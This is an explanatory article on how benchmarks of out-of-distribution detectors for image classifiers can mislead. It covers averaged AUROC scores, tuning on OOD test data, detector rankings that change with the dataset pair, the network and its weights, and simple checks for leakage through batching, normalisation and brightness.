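When AUROC scores are close to 1, even a slight overlap between the OOD data and the ID classes can decide which detector ranks higher. If 40 out of 10,000 OOD images look like ID data, a detector that separates the rest perfectly scores 0.998.

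Averaging over OOD datasets hides weaknesses in a different way. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use two near-OOD sets (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and four far-OOD sets (MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365). Here are two invented detectors on such a benchmark:

| Detector | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Average of all six | Average of the two group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.99 each | 0.93 | 0.90 |
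| B | 0.86 and 0.88 | 0.95 each | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A has the higher average if every dataset counts equally, because the benchmark has more far-OOD sets, but B does if the near-OOD and far-OOD groups count equally. Neither average shows how weak A is on near-OOD data. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 33%, while A's near-OOD average of 0.81 corresponds to about 66%.

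The ranking of real detectors also changes between near-OOD and far-OOD data. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compared 28 detectors with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID data. For each ID dataset, different detectors came first on near-OOD and far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10, for example, the distance to the nearest training examples was best on the near-OOD sets and the Gram-matrix detector was best on the far-OOD sets.

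### Tuning on the OOD test set

Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the weight of DUQ's penalty. Tuning them by the AUROC on the OOD test set makes the detector look better than it will be on other OOD data.

Suppose a detector adds up two measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID data. One OOD dataset shifts the first measurement by 2, and another shifts the second by 2. With equal weights, the AUROC is 0.84 on both datasets. An experimenter who tunes the weights on the first dataset will give the second measurement no weight. The AUROC then rises to 0.92 on the first dataset and falls to 0.50 on the second, but the drop won't appear in a paper that reports results only for the first.

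Tuning can appear to help even when a setting has no effect. If 20 settings are equally good and their AUROCs vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of the 20 AUROCs will on average be about 0.019 above their true level. That is almost as large as the gap between architectures in the DUQ paper.

Zhang and colleagues name several earlier papers that used test samples to choose settings, including the 2018 papers that introduced the ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors. They also criticise the first version of their own benchmark. It supplied OOD training images from classes that also appeared in the OOD test data, which turned the test into ordinary supervised classification.

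Their newer version provides separate OOD images for tuning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't occur in the test data. But the other TinyImageNet images form one of the near-OOD test sets, so tuning could still favour settings that respond to how TinyImageNet images look. The ImageNet benchmarks have the same weakness, because their tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also a test set.

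Novello and colleagues split each OOD dataset in half. In one experiment they tried all 378 pairs of their 28 detectors on the first half and tested the best pair on the second. Their various ways of choosing combinations improved on the best single detector by up to 4.5 percentage points. Testing on different images from the same datasets is fair for a user who already has examples of what the detector must reject, which is the situation Novello and colleagues describe. Their separate experiment, in which they chose the combinations on other datasets, is more relevant to a user without such examples.

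In their FashionMNIST experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues avoided tuning the penalty weight on the OOD test set, MNIST, by choosing it according to the AUROC on a third dataset, NotMNIST. A weight of 0.05 gave the best result on both NotMNIST and MNIST, and they take this as a sign that the strategy is reasonable.

The evidence for that is thin, because a weight of 0.5 did equally well on NotMNIST. On MNIST it scored 0.023 lower, which would have put DUQ behind the Mahalanobis distance. The classifier was slightly more accurate with the smaller weight (92.4% against 92.0%), but the NotMNIST results alone couldn't have determined which weight to choose. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that one can't generally rely on a third dataset to resemble the OOD data of interest.

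The DUQ paper used no OOD data to choose the weight for CIFAR-10. It chose the weight whose scores best separated the validation images that DUQ classified correctly from those it misclassified. These images come from the ID dataset, so anyone with labelled ID data can do the same. The chosen weight also worked well on SVHN, and the paper prefers this method to using a third dataset.

### Rankings that change with the pair and the network

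By 2021 there was good evidence that no popular detector was best on every dataset pair. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran four detectors on 16 dataset pairs, using the ResNet-34 architecture throughout. The first detector scores an image by its highest class probability. The second, ODIN, also uses the highest class probability, but softens the probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance. The fourth is their own method, POD, which averages an image's distances to training examples of each class and takes the smallest average.

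The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one detector beat another, first without any OOD data for tuning and then after ODIN and the Mahalanobis method could tune on OOD samples:

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data | All training data, tuned | 10% of training data, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
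| ODIN beats highest class probability | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |

Reducing the training data reversed the ranking of Mahalanobis and ODIN, although the detectors and dataset pairs stayed the same. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis did worse because it has to estimate how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of data. With little training data, POD beat Mahalanobis on 10 pairs, but tuning Mahalanobis on OOD samples reduced that to 6.

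Counts like these ignore how large each win was. They also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 16 pairs share only three ID datasets and so aren't independent tests.

Two artificial examples show why neither kind of score is always better. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both classes and far from the boundary between them. The classifier is very confident about them, so the highest class probability has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, but a few unusual training points lie near them. The class probability now has an AUROC of 1, while the distance has an AUROC of only 0.325.

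In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on the same ID dataset, ImageNet, and ran 21 detectors on each. They tested on eight OOD sets in four groups: near-OOD, far-OOD, MNIST with FashionMNIST, and simple artificial images.

They then calculated how much each source contributed to the variation in AUROC. The group of OOD sets explained 34%, though some of this may come from ID objects in the images of SSB-hard, which is in the near-OOD group. The interaction between network and detector came next, at 21%, meaning that a detector's advantage depends on the network it runs on. For example, suppose detector A scores 0.90 on one network and 0.80 on another, while B scores 0.80 and 0.90. The two detectors have the same average, as do the two networks, but testing on only one network would make one detector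 look clearly better.

The SCALE detector, which rescales a network's activations, had the best mean rank across networks, but that rank was only 5.15 out of 21 (95% confidence interval [CI] 4.08 to 6.22). The Gram-matrix detector had a mean rank of 6.54 (95% CI 5.84 to 7.24).

SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed best, or nearly best, on the original ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues think these methods are over-specialised to the kind of network on which researchers probably developed them. The original network may also be fairly favourable in general, since the steadier Gram-matrix detector lost 1.7% on average on the other networks.

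A more accurate classifier isn't reliably a better detector. Among networks with accuracy up to the original's 76.2%, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, they were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

Tuning on classification errors, as van Amersfoort and colleagues did, may help to choose a setting for one detector, but the same experiment shows that it would be a poor way to choose between detectors. Across the 56 networks, the highest class probability separated correctly classified from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.50 for the Gram-matrix detector. When Krumpl and colleagues tested how well the three separated misclassified ID images from OOD images, the order was reversed, with AUROCs of 0.68, 0.84 and 0.90 respectively.

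Even two copies of "ResNet-50" from the same software library can produce different rankings. In 2025, Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared the older and newer weights that PyTorch's image library, torchvision, provides for this network. The AUROCs are for ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset:

| Detector | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights, final layer retrained |
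|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.830 | 0.728 | 0.831 |
| ASH | 0.840 | 0.535 | 0.817 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| NNGuide | 0.867 | 0.658 | 0.775 |
| *Classification accuracy* | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |

NNGuide, which combines the energy score with similarity to training images, falls from first place to third with the newer weights. The nearest-neighbour distance rises from last to first because its AUROC barely changes while the other methods get much worse. Xiong and colleagues report that the newer weights raise accuracy by about 4% and lower AUROC by 12%.

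They trace most of the damage to two techniques in the newer training recipe. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Both lowered the largest logit, by a greater percentage for ID images than for OOD images. Suppose the largest logit is 10 for an ID image and 8 for an OOD image. If the first falls by 30% and the second by 10%, they become 7 and 7.2, and a detector that treats small logits as a sign of OOD data ranks the two images in the wrong order.

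The last column of the table supports this explanation. Xiong and colleagues retrained only the final layer, without label smoothing or mixup. The features and the nearest-neighbour result stayed the same, but the largest logit's result recovered completely and ASH recovered most of its loss. Two reported results for "ResNet-50" are therefore hard to compare unless both papers specify the weights.

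### Checks anyone can run

The first check is to score an image by itself and then with various companions:

```
reload the trained network
a = OOD score of image x in a batch of its own
for companions in (ID images, OOD images, a mixture of both):
    reload the trained network
    b = OOD score of x in a batch with these companions
    print b - a
```

Every difference should be zero apart from tiny rounding errors. A larger difference means that the other images in the batch affect the score, probably because batch normalisation is using the batch's own statistics. Reloading matters because a network in training mode changes its stored averages with every batch. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, can also produce differences, so it's worth scoring the same batch twice as well.

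The other images in the batch should include some very unusual ones, because ordinary ID images have nearly the same statistics as the training data and may hardly change the score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a single input with very different activations can make a whole batch easy to detect. The check can't detect wrong input normalisation, which happens before batching, or stored averages that were already wrong in the saved network.

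The second check measures how much the batches affect the AUROC:

```
reload the trained network
s1 = OOD scores with ID and OOD images in separate batches
reload the trained network
s2 = OOD scores with all images shuffled together before batching
put s2 back in the order of s1
print AUROC(s1), AUROC(s2), largest difference between s1 and s2
```

A detector's AUROC should be the same whether each batch contains one dataset or a shuffled mix of both. If it falls from 0.97 to 0.86 after shuffling, the detector has benefited from batches that contain only one dataset. The individual scores need checking too, because they can change without changing the AUROC. A detector designed to judge groups of inputs will fail both checks without being faulty. Shuffling doesn't reveal whether the two datasets were normalised with different constants, and it doesn't lower an AUROC that is high because the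 datasets are easy to tell apart.

Printing the mean and standard deviation that the code applies to each dataset, and comparing them with those used in training, is a way to check input normalisation. The smallest and largest normalised pixel values are also useful. In the FashionMNIST experiment, a black pixel should be −0.81 in both datasets, and a value of −0.42 in the digits means the code used MNIST's own constants.

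A stronger version sends half of the ID test images through the OOD data loader and treats them as OOD. With 5,000 images in each half, the AUROC should be between about 0.49 and 0.51, and anything further from 0.5 suggests that the two loaders process images differently. This version misses constants that are wrong in both loaders, although the printed values would reveal them. Neither version can detect resizing or compression done before the files were saved.

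The next check replaces the detector with a score based only on an image's mean brightness, or only on its file size after saving every image at the same dimensions in the same lossless format. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction is a warning that this property alone partly separates the two datasets. If brightness alone reaches 0.90 and the real detector 0.92, the test provides little evidence about whether the detector recognises unfamiliar objects. The neighbouring-pixel score that beat an ordinary classifier on the badly resized LSUN images was a check of this kind.

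A brightness AUROC near 0.5 rules out only a general tendency for one dataset to be brighter. The datasets may still differ in colour or texture, or one of them may contain both the darkest and the brightest images. A high brightness AUROC doesn't prove that the detector being evaluated uses brightness. Checking whether its scores also rise or fall with brightness within each dataset helps to test this.

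Swapping the pair takes more work because it requires a model trained on the other dataset. A sharp fall in AUROC, especially to below 0.5, suggests that the score depends on which dataset is simpler or more varied, as with DiffPath on CelebA and SVHN. Some difference is normal because one direction can be harder. The swap can't reveal a cue that works in both directions. If one dataset is much brighter than the other, for example, a detector that flags unusual brightness will do well either way.

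A paper should report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, with the AUROC for each dataset. If a detector's near-OOD AUROC is far below its far-OOD AUROC, as with detector A, it mainly catches obvious cases. Separate figures don't show whether a near-OOD set is hard because its classes are similar to the ID classes or because its images contain ID objects. Looking through the 50 near-OOD images with the lowest OOD scores takes only a few minutes and often reveals objects that the detector was right to accept.
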